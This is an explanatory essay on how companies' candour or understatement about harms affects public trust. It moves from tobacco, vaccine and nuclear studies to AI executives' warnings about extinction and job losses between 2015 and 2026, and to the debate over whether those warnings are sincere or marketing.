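The Harris Poll (2013) asked 2,250 American adults which of 19 industries were honest enough that they would "normally believe a statement" from a company in that industry. Only 3% chose tobacco companies, 4% oil companies and 6% social media. Supermarkets ranked highest at 30%, and 42% chose "none of these". The Harris Poll's *Oil, Pharmaceutical, Health Insurance, Banking, Tobacco and Utilities Top the List* (2011) gives the earlier figures.

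| Industry | 2003 | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | 40% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Computer hardware | 27% | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| Banks | 35% | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| Car manufacturers | 14% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Social media | not asked | not asked | 8% | 6% |
| Managed care (health plans such as HMOs) | 4% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Oil | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Tobacco | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

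Forty years of denial may partly explain the bottom row, but the poll can't show that. The series starts in 2003, five years after the tobacco settlement, so there is no figure from before the companies' papers came out. People also have good reason to dislike cigarette companies because cigarettes kill people, however honest the companies are about it. To separate the two causes, a pollster would need to ask about an equally deadly industry that had always been candid about the harm, and this poll doesn't include one.

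Other rows suggest that an industry can score very low without deceiving people about health. Health plans scored about as low as oil companies, presumably because people resent them for refusing to pay for treatment. Banks lost 23 points between 2003 and 2011, a period that included a financial crisis. Social media companies were already at 8% in 2011, eight years before Instagram's researchers began the surveys that Frances Haugen leaked, so those surveys cannot explain the score. The pollsters thought the figures reflected both people's own dealings with an industry and its press coverage.

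Daily Research News' *Government Regulation on Industry* (2003) reported that people tended to want more government regulation of industries they trusted less. A promoter who played down a harm to avoid regulation could therefore increase support for it by losing the public's trust. But the link is loose, since in 2003, 57% of Americans wanted more regulation of drug companies and only 44% wanted more of tobacco companies, which they trusted less.

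The closest newer figure comes from *Encouraging Acceptance of Covid-19 Vaccines* (2021), which reports that 20% of respondents had a good deal of trust in drug companies for information about coronavirus vaccines, compared with 58% for doctors, nurses and pharmacists. This figure can't be added to the Harris series, because the question allowed degrees of trust and concerned a single product.

### Good news, bad news and prior trust

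Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) is the best-known study of how people gain and lose trust in a hazardous industry. Slovic gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear plant in their community. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how strongly from 1 to 7.

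Bad news affected credibility much more than good news did. Covering up a safety problem damaged it a lot, while a year without problems improved it little. The most helpful good news was that local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down, which very few promoters would offer voluntarily.

The students were predicting their own reactions, though, and some of the difference may come from the choice of items, since a cover-up is a bigger event than an uneventful year. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the idea in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, and found that people's existing trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. This may help explain how Kehoe kept his standing for years after Patterson published strong evidence against him.

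### Whether candour pays

If bad news does so much damage, a promoter might do better to announce it before others do. Trial lawyers call this "stealing thunder." For example, a defense lawyer may tell the jury about a client's criminal record before the prosecution can.

A similar online experiment in December 2020 involved 2,165 people and an imaginary Covid-19 vaccine. Giving people a range for how safe and effective the vaccine might be, instead of a single figure, did not make them less willing to take it. When the results then turned out worse than expected but still inside the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had seen a single figure.

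*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague reassurance with open statements of a vaccine's good or bad features. People who read about the bad features were less willing to have the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't increase willingness, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

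In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen acknowledges that politicians who want people vaccinated quickly have a reason to tone down the negatives. He argues that people who hesitate because of a disclosed drawback at least have a reason that officials can discuss with them. That is a fair point for a health service, which will need the public's trust again in the next epidemic, but it is less persuasive to a company that needs to sell something this year.

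*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) gives promoters evidence on whether one-sided publicity increases trust compared with balanced information. The researchers rewrote official British texts written to persuade so that they included risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. In one experiment, 1,034 adults read about a proposed nuclear power plant. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the balanced text's trustworthiness at 4.92 and the persuasive text's at 4.70. They rated the trustworthiness of the unnamed people behind the texts at 4.63 and 4.35, respectively.

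But the people who read the persuasive text were more in favour of building the plant. They trusted it less and it still worked better. (Nobody asked them about this plant beforehand, so the persuasive text may have won support, or the balanced one may have lost it.)

In the other experiment, on Covid-19 vaccines, readers trusted the balanced and persuasive texts about equally and were about as willing to have the vaccine after reading either one. Most of them already thought well of the vaccines. In both experiments, mainly the neutral and sceptical readers found the balanced text more trustworthy. Among the roughly 14% with the most favourable opinions of the vaccines, the persuasive text did slightly better. A promoter speaking to investors and enthusiasts may therefore gain nothing by being candid, while one speaking to a suspicious town would probably gain some trust.

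Exaggerating uncertainty about a settled question also misleads people, and is close to what the cigarette companies did. In 2025 the American health agency CDC changed its text on vaccines and autism to emphasise uncertainty, although the research is fairly clear that there is no link. University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment that tested the wording on nearly 3,000 Americans and found that even subtle changes can significantly affect how people see both vaccines and the authorities.

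### Apology and denial

Unlike the public in the historical cases, none of those readers later learned that somebody had misled them. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) comes closer to the historical cases. In the study, 200 business students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter said the accountant had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. The accountant then either apologised or denied it.

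An apology generally worked better than a denial when someone was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret a single act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so people infer little about someone's ability from one mistake and can believe a promise to do better. But most people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so they conclude that someone who admits to cheating once is dishonest.

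In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. Overall, when the ruling was guilty, a denial damaged trust more than an apology. But when the offence was deliberate, the accountant who had falsely denied it did hardly any worse on most measures than the one who had apologised. Neither response restored trust to its level before the accusation.

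If people treat companies the same way, a company that has deliberately hidden a harm has little reason to confess before someone proves it, and it has a reason to describe what it did as incompetence. TEPCO's 2012 admission mixed its fears of the public with many ordinary failings. However, the accountant was a stranger whom the students watched for only a few minutes. Smokers heard denials for decades while their friends fell ill, and the repetition probably made a difference. A company's lawyers also have their own reasons to prefer denial.

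### Disbelieved when right

Someone who has often lied may later have something true and useful to say. Tobacco companies now sell products that are probably less dangerous than cigarettes, and a smoker who can't or won't quit would benefit from knowing which ones.

IQOS is a device from Philip Morris International that heats tobacco without burning it. In July 2020 the American regulator, the FDA, allowed the company to say that switching completely from cigarettes reduces a smoker's exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that switching reduces the risk of disease, because it didn't think the evidence for that was good enough.

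East, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *I perceive it to be less harmful*, interviewed 30 current and former IQOS users in London. Many remembered the company's claims, often in a stronger form than the advertisements, such as "90% healthier". They also remembered its history. "Philip Morris have lied to us before about cigarettes," said a man of 36, who wondered whether it was lying about IQOS too. (Philip Morris International separated from the American company in 2008, but it kept the name.)

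Most of the interviewees nevertheless thought IQOS was less harmful than smoking, and 22 of the 30 were still using it. Some described their own belief as hope or pretence. So distrust had made them uncertain without putting them off the product. Because East and colleagues interviewed only people who had used IQOS regularly, the sample would have excluded anyone whom distrust had put off entirely. The interviewees' doubts were reasonable, because the same industry had sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who were worried about their health.

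Wackowski, Rashid and colleagues (2020) spoke to a wider range of people for *Smokers' and Young Adult Non-Smokers' Perceptions*. They held 12 small focus groups in New Jersey with 32 smokers and 25 young non-smokers, and showed them statements that e-cigarettes or snus (a moist tobacco placed under the lip) are less harmful than smoking. The case for the snus claim was fairly strong, and the FDA authorised such a claim for one brand in October 2019.

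Many participants doubted the statements, and some asked who had written them. But they also had doubts because they thought e-cigarettes were too new for anyone to know how harmful they were, or that nicotine itself was the danger. The interviews also took place during an outbreak of lung injuries among people who vaped, and some participants had concluded from the news that vaping was worse than smoking. Hardly any of the smokers wanted to switch completely, and some simply liked cigarettes.

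Health agencies may have added to the confusion. In their commentary *Tobacco Harm Reduction as a Path to Restore Trust in Tobacco Control*, Antin, Hunt and Annechino (2021) criticise American campaigns built on the message that there is "no safe tobacco". The message is true but omits that some products are much less harmful than others. Some people in their Californian studies had switched from vaping back to cigarettes because they thought cigarettes were less dangerous.

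This harm is real and may well include deaths. We don't know how much of it comes from the companies' old lies, because past deception, alarming news and official messages all push smokers towards the same mistaken belief. Some smokers in the interviews gave the industry's lies as a reason for doubt, but the interviews covered only 87 people in London and New Jersey, so they don't show how common that is.

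### Whether distrust spreads

Besides distrusting the company, some of the IQOS users thought that scientists who worked with it might have taken a "pay off". The users were also wary of research from rival tobacco companies, which they thought might twist results to damage a competitor. So an honest researcher funded by the company, or a rival with an accurate finding, would have trouble convincing them.

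Some participants still trusted the government enough to assume that the British authorities would not have allowed a very dangerous product to be sold. Participants also said that information from the health service or a cancer charity would give them more confidence. The 2021 vaccine figures fit this pattern, since people who distrusted drug companies could still ask a nurse. An industry's lost credibility does less harm if the public has somebody else to believe.

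Distrust does sometimes spread more widely. Antin and colleagues cite focus groups in Connecticut in which smokers suspected that the tobacco industry and the government jointly ran anti-smoking campaigns. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that important information was missing, and about 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. Poor explanation may therefore have done more damage than concealment. The figures rely on people's own accounts of why their views changed, and they don't apply to the whole public because everyone surveyed was already hesitant.

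### Who paid, and when

In the best-documented cases, the people who understated a harm had often left before their companies had to pay for it. The cigarette companies published the Frank Statement in 1954 and signed the Master Settlement Agreement in 1998. At 5% inter, a company can cover a dollar due in 44 years by setting aside about 12 cents now. An executive who knew in 1954 what the settlement would cost could still have decided that denial was good business, and he would have retired long before the payments began.

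Later managers had to deal with the consequences of understatement. Ethyl's managers in the 1990s met suspicion about their manganese additive partly because of what the company had done with lead seventy years earlier. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned in 2002 over inspection records, some of which staff had falsified in the 1980s. Members of the public suffered more than these managers did. Smokers got cancer, and children breathed lead from exhaust fumes, though it isn't clear that Ethyl knew how dangerous the fumes were.

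The delay is sometimes shorter. Too many people knew about the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study for it to stay secret, and in 1965 it took only a few months for a critic to publicly accuse the agency of suppressing it. Congress abolished the agency ten years later. People can also forget what was exposed, as they had forgotten the public dispute over Ethyl within fifty years.

So understatement could benefit the people who practised it, especially if the harm was slow to appear and few outsiders knew about it. It was much worse for the organisation over several decades, and worse still for everyone else. This suggests that a warning about future credibility will do little to restrain a manager who expects to be in the job for only five years.

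### Measured effects and the automation case

The measured effects are mostly small and immediate. Researchers have shown that the wording of a single message can change trust by a fraction of a point, that openly admitting drawbacks can make people more trusting but less willing to go ahead, and that a stranger who makes a false denial can lose very little trust. The long-term effect is an inference from history. The exposure of the cigarette companies' papers very likely damaged the companies' credibility, since smokers say it did, but nobody used the same question before and after to measure belief in the companies' statements.

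The automation case counts against a general rule that reassuring the public ruins a promoter's reputation. Manufacturers and computer makers were right about the total number of jobs, and there is little sign that people stopped believing them. Computer hardware was among the most trusted industries in every Harris survey from 2003 to 2013. Most of these promoters seem to have believed what they said, so the case isn't a clean test of strategic understatement. But Benjamin Fairless had ignored the workers who lost their trades, and his industry doesn't seem to have lost credibility for it. Those workers had the most reason to stop believing such promises, but a national poll would hardly have registered a loss of trust in a few towns like Altoona.

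## AI developers who warned about their own technology, 2015 to 2025

Manufacturers in the 1950s told the public that automation would leave plenty of work for everyone. Since 2015, several people who run AI companies have told the public that their technology might put millions out of work or kill everyone. Other leaders in the industry called such warnings irresponsible. Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique, so AI developers may be exaggerating harm in some cases as well as understating it in others.

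### Altman and the founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine pursuing some other goal might wipe people out because they were in the way, much as we wash bacteria off our hands without hating them. He considered an engineered virus more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

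In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president, which suggests he took the risk seriously even though his conference remark sounds like a joke.

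Altman's private emails are better evidence of what he believed. Many became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against him, which a judge dismissed in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman tells Musk on 25 May 2015 that he has been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a new laboratory that would "aggressively support all regulation". That November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman was not writing these emails for the public, but he was trying to recruit Musk, who already shared the worry.

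The emails also show some calculation. In one from 24 June, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman called safety "a first-class requirement" and then suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. In December, while they were drafting OpenAI's announcement, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The opening paragraphs they exchanged promised to benefit humanity and didn't mention extinction, so the founders were using a noble purpose to recruit people but were not yet using fear.

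### Two weeks in May 2023

By 2023 OpenAI had a famous product, ChatGPT. On 16 May that year, Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He suggested licences and safety tests for AI models above a certain capability level. Senator Richard Blumenthal then read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

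In his testimony, Altman at first talked only about jobs. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature" and would automate some jobs away entirely, but that there would be far greater jobs afterwards. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear and said he doubted it was employment. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would do the world serious harm, and added, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

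Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 sentence about the end of humanity to him, but Altman did not repeat the warning. He may have been following Blumenthal's cue about jobs, or being careful under oath. If he still believed what he had written in 2015, he gave the senators a milder picture of the risk than his own, though nothing shows why. His answer also fits poorly with the claim that he sold his product through fear.

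Altman was more definite about the products OpenAI had already released, telling the senators that their benefits "vastly outweigh the risks". His warnings were about technology that might come later. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. "At its core, AI is just a tool," she said. IBM had been making versions of that claim since the 1950s.

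Two weeks later, Altman signed a statement that used the word he had avoided, "extinction". The non-profit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on 30 May. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

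The sentence contains no probability, date or promise. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, and signing did not oblige them to do anything.

### Amodei's forecast about office jobs

Amodei was much more specific in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), saying AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said only that this could happen, but readers can check the numbers in 2030. So far they look too pessimistic. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. By then Amodei had also softened his tone.

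Amodei also said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. This accusation of strategic understatement came from inside the industry. Axios gave it some support by reporting that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same concern, and that chief executives were afraid to talk about it. But Axios named none of them, so readers cannot compare their private remarks with their public ones. Some may have said nothing in public about jobs, which would be silence rather than understatement.

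Amodei had an obvious stake in the forecast. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his models' ability to write code, and Anthropic sells those models to businesses. His warning that software would soon do the work of junior office staff was also an advertisement to their employers. However, he also suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models, which he said was obviously "not in my economic interest". Suggesting the tax to a reporter cost Anthropic almost nothing, though the tax itself would have cost it a lot of money if Congress had adopted it.

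### The leaders who disagreed

Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the danger for most of this period. In 2016, according to a journalist's email in the OpenAI archive, he said that people who "fearmonger" about AI were worrying about something far-fetched, and that widespread disease and violence were more likely disasters. In July 2017 he took a question on Facebook Live about Musk, who had called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Zuckerberg called the "doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible" (Axios, 2017). Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited" (Fortune, 2017).

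The journalist Cade Metz has written that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, partly because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Zuckerberg privately thought AI was dangerous, so his optimism about it appears to have been sincere.

CIO Dive reported in 2018 that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, similarly called fears of mass unemployment "unimaginative" and didn't believe AI could conquer humans, though he was worried about autonomous weapons. In 2023 he described large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as "incredibly powerful", according to GeekWire. He was still playing down job losses in June 2026, after Prometheus, an AI company he co-founded, had raised $12 billion at a valuation of about $41 billion, according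 to Fortune (2026).

Executives who dismissed predictions of AI catastrophe still advertised how many people AI could replace. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. The makers of engine-block machinery had similarly boasted to buyers about how many workers their machines could replace.

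### The claim that warnings are marketing

Olson (2026) argued in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that "fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

One explanation of how warnings could help sell AI is that they signal power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely answer your work emails. But customers want a product that does what they tell it, and an AI that might turn on its makers is a poor choice for that. The vaccine experiments also count against this explanation, because reading about drawbacks made people more trusting but less willing to have the vaccine. Altman's testimony suggests that a company might avoid this problem by warning about future models, which needn't put anyone off the current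 one.

Critics also say that the warnings attract investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of disaster generate press and impress investors, and Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering enormous share offerings. This argument is more plausible, because investors are paying for what AI may become. But Bezos raised $12 billion while telling people not to worry. Promoters can tell investors that a technology will be powerful without calling it dangerous, and it is hard to see how mentioning the danger would help them raise money.

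Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He argues that warnings about the future make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that official American and European papers on AI from 2016 and 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Some months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender making a similar complaint about environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

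Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings came first, but not that they caused what followed. Politicians had other reasons to be lenient with the industry, and the Act passed anyway. The 2023 Senate hearing also doesn't fit his account very well. The senators asked about elections, jobs and children, and Altman called AI's ability to manipulate voters one of his "areas of greatest concern". Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

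The last premise is that the companies want rules that suit them. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses them of using extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* had already called Altman's request for regulation "a smart maneuver", since a company that welcomes rules can help write them. A rich company can obtain a licence more easily than a poor one. But in May 2015, when Altman promised to support regulation, his laboratory didn't exist and Google was the dominant company, so rules that favoured incumbents would have hurt him.

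### The replies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all of these stories "clearly false". His best argument is that several of the speakers held their views before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion of superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he talked publicly about his fear of an arms race between AI developers.

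The early discussions that Alexander cites make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell Anthropic's models. They are weaker evidence about his motives for the jobs forecast, because they are about superintelligence and arms races, not office work. The evidence is also weaker for Altman, because he proposed an AI laboratory only three months after his blog post.

Alexander also points to scientists with no company to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Academics do benefit when people think their field is very important,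 as Herbert Simon's generation did, but they gain nothing from Anthropic's sales.

The view is therefore respectable, and many independent people hold it, but that doesn't explain why a company chooses to publicise it. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and still thinks the warnings work as advertising, "intentional or not". A sincere belief can also be good for business, in which case the speaker has no reason to keep quiet about it.

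A third reply is that hardly any other industry advertises by warning that its own product is dangerous. A company that sells burglar alarms warns about burglars, not about the alarm harming the family. Kayser-Bril agrees, noting that even the nuclear industry always minimised its catastrophes. He sees the difference as a sign of a radically new strategy, while Alexander thinks such a strategy would be "incredibly dumb". If other companies have avoided it for a century, the simpler explanation is that it usually doesn't increase sales.

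### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Sincerity and marketing predict different behaviour in a few situations:

| Evidence | If the speaker is sincere | If the warning is mainly marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers | As worried as the public statements | Calmer than the public statements |
| A binding rule that would cost the company money | The company supports it, or objects only to details | The company opposes it, unless rivals would suffer more |
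| Fear starts to put off customers or politicians | The warnings continue | The warnings fade |

The private papers suggest that the warnings were sincere, at least in 2015. They also show that concern about harm and commercial ambition can exist in the same company. Alexander cites a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation to OpenAI's executives, in which Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

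Developers' record on binding rules is less flattering. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Their opposition weakens the theory that big companies wanted strict rules in order to drive out small ones. OpenAI's opposition is also hard to reconcile with Altman's request to Congress the year before for a licensing system.

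Altman's tone changed as well. By September 2024 he was writing that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable. He may have become less worried, or he may have decided that gloom was bad for a large company. Olson notes that executives now talk less about extinction and more about jobs and cybersecurity, which are closer to what they sell. But executives who sincerely worried about risk would also shift their attention to those harms as the models became capable of causing them.

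### How this differs from the older cases

Ethyl and the cigarette companies admitted harm when forced to. The AI developers who gave these warnings described a harm before it had happened, without a leak or a lawsuit forcing them to, and some of them may have overstated it. The executives who dismissed the danger behaved more like earlier promoters, but no document yet shows that Zuckerberg or Bezos privately thought the danger was greater than he said.

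Altman's testimony somewhat resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study of 1957, which shows how alarming figures can be useful to a promoter. The commission published the study when it needed Congress to insure reactors. His testimony also resembles the evidence industry gave on automation in 1955, when it spoke confidently about the total number of jobs but vaguely about who would lose theirs.

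The closest precedent is Asilomar, where scientists also warned about their own work and hoped to influence the rules. Paul Berg, one of those scientists, had postponed his own experiment before he asked others to postpone theirs. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed an open letter asking for a pause in the training of more powerful AI models, but Kayser-Bril points out that none of them paused.

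## Softer words on jobs and new alarm about safety, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, WIRED reported that people inside OpenAI said the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm that AI might do. Most critics of the AI developers' warnings had nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies were exaggerating.

### The complaint from OpenAI's economists

According to Landymore's *Closed Book*, four sources told WIRED that at least two of OpenAI's economic researchers had quit in frustration. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Other people told WIRED that OpenAI preferred to publicise good news, such as a finding that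 its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that because the company puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that a company that finds a problem should help solve it. Cunningham's former colleagues could also have read the message as a request to hold bad news until the company had an answer ready.

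According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who specialises in damage control. This arrangement makes the economists harder to believe because it gives Lehane an interest in what they publish, though it doesn't show that he blocked anything. Miles Brundage, who ran OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had also complained that it was hard to publish there, but he wrote that this was because the company was so prominent that its outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles". A slow review of that kind can delay favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones.

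The larger gap is that none of these accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI withheld, or describes its findings. With Meta's Project Mercury, outsiders at least know what the researchers did and the direction of the result. OpenAI also didn't avoid the subject of AI and work altogether. It later published *The AI jobs transition framework*, which warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact", and in 2025 Altman was still predicting a severe shock to the labour market.

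### Lehane's appeal

In April 2026 Lehane asked the whole industry to talk differently about AI. He called some of the conversation "not necessarily responsible" and said that when people voice such ideas, "they do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*).

He was thinking of violence. The week before, a 20-year-old man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, and authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned of human extinction. In Indiana, someone had fired 13 bullets into the house of a city councilman who supported a data centre. Public opinion was also turning against AI. In an NBC News poll, 26% of American voters viewed it positively and 46% negatively.

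Lehane wanted companies to explain why AI would be "really good" for people and their families. He also argued that the extreme forecasts "haven't come to fruition". Unemployment was 4.3% in March, and most of the 6,000 executives in one survey had seen little effect from AI on their operations.

Few of the earlier promoters said publicly that they chose their words for fear of the reaction. TEPCO did, but only after a disaster. Lehane's fear was easier to sympathise with than a cigarette company's, since somebody had just attacked his boss's house. He also seems to have believed the milder account he recommended.

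### Four executives on jobs

Milder forecasts followed within weeks. In late May, CTV News covered Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) covered Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave dates for Amodei's statements.

| Speaker | Earlier forecast | Statement in May or June 2026 |
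|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs | "my intuitions were just off" |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | If AI does 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10%" |
| Suleyman (Microsoft) | White-collar tasks "will be fully automated by AI within the next 12 to 18 months" | AI will help people with their tasks and not replace their roles |
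| Huang (Nvidia) | AI will create as many jobs as it displaces | "I think we're scaring people and that's irresponsible" |

Huang had long disagreed with the gloomy forecasts and was now saying so more loudly. Suleyman presented his statement as a clarification, and in February he had indeed spoken of tasks, of which a job usually has many. But his statement was still a retreat, because a worker whose tasks are all "fully automated" has no work left for AI to help with.

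Altman made the clearest admission, telling a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that he was "delighted to be wrong". The same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale".

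Amodei didn't give up his warning either. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He made the remark about the remaining 10% in May, at a press briefing on financial services with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. He returned to his warning in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He said he had issued his warnings to give governments and companies time to adapt. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) added that if AI could replace labour across most of the economy, retraining might fail and governments would have to think about how fast to let it spread.

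The two positions are compatible, because people can earn a living from the last 10% of a job until AI learns to do that too. But Amodei gave bankers the reassuring part of this view and lawmakers the worrying part. In 1955 the makers of automatic machinery had given the public the reassuring part. Unlike them, Amodei published the worrying part under his own name, where any banker could read it.

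### Whether the evidence had changed

The simplest explanation for the softer forecasts is that the job losses hadn't come. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found in July that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose work is often automated with Claude, the company's AI model, than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg noted that unemployment was 4.2% in June, a rate the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the jobs site Indeed rose more than 18% over a year, while openings of all kinds fell 4.3%.

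The layoffs are harder to interpret. Axios lists Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify among the companies that tied workforce restructurings to AI. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May, after projecting that it would spend at least $125 billion on AI in 2026.

But employers choose what to blame for their cuts. Huang called it "too lazy" for chief executives to connect AI with job losses, and thought they did it to sound smart. A former Microsoft executive told Axios that layoffs help companies pay for AI, and that AI then becomes a convenient explanation for any cut. Amazon's chief executive had said in 2025 that AI would shrink the workforce, but the company attributed its 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 to a simpler management structure.

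McCrory noted that employers had been hiring fewer young people, the group Amodei had warned about, into the jobs most exposed to AI. Platformer wrote that there was no AI jobs crisis yet but that the warning signs were "blinking yellow". On the other hand, a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs found that the companies spending most on AI had increased their staff about 10% faster than similar companies that hadn't adopted it. But AI may not have caused the extra hiring, since a company that is growing anyway has more money to spend on both AI and staff.

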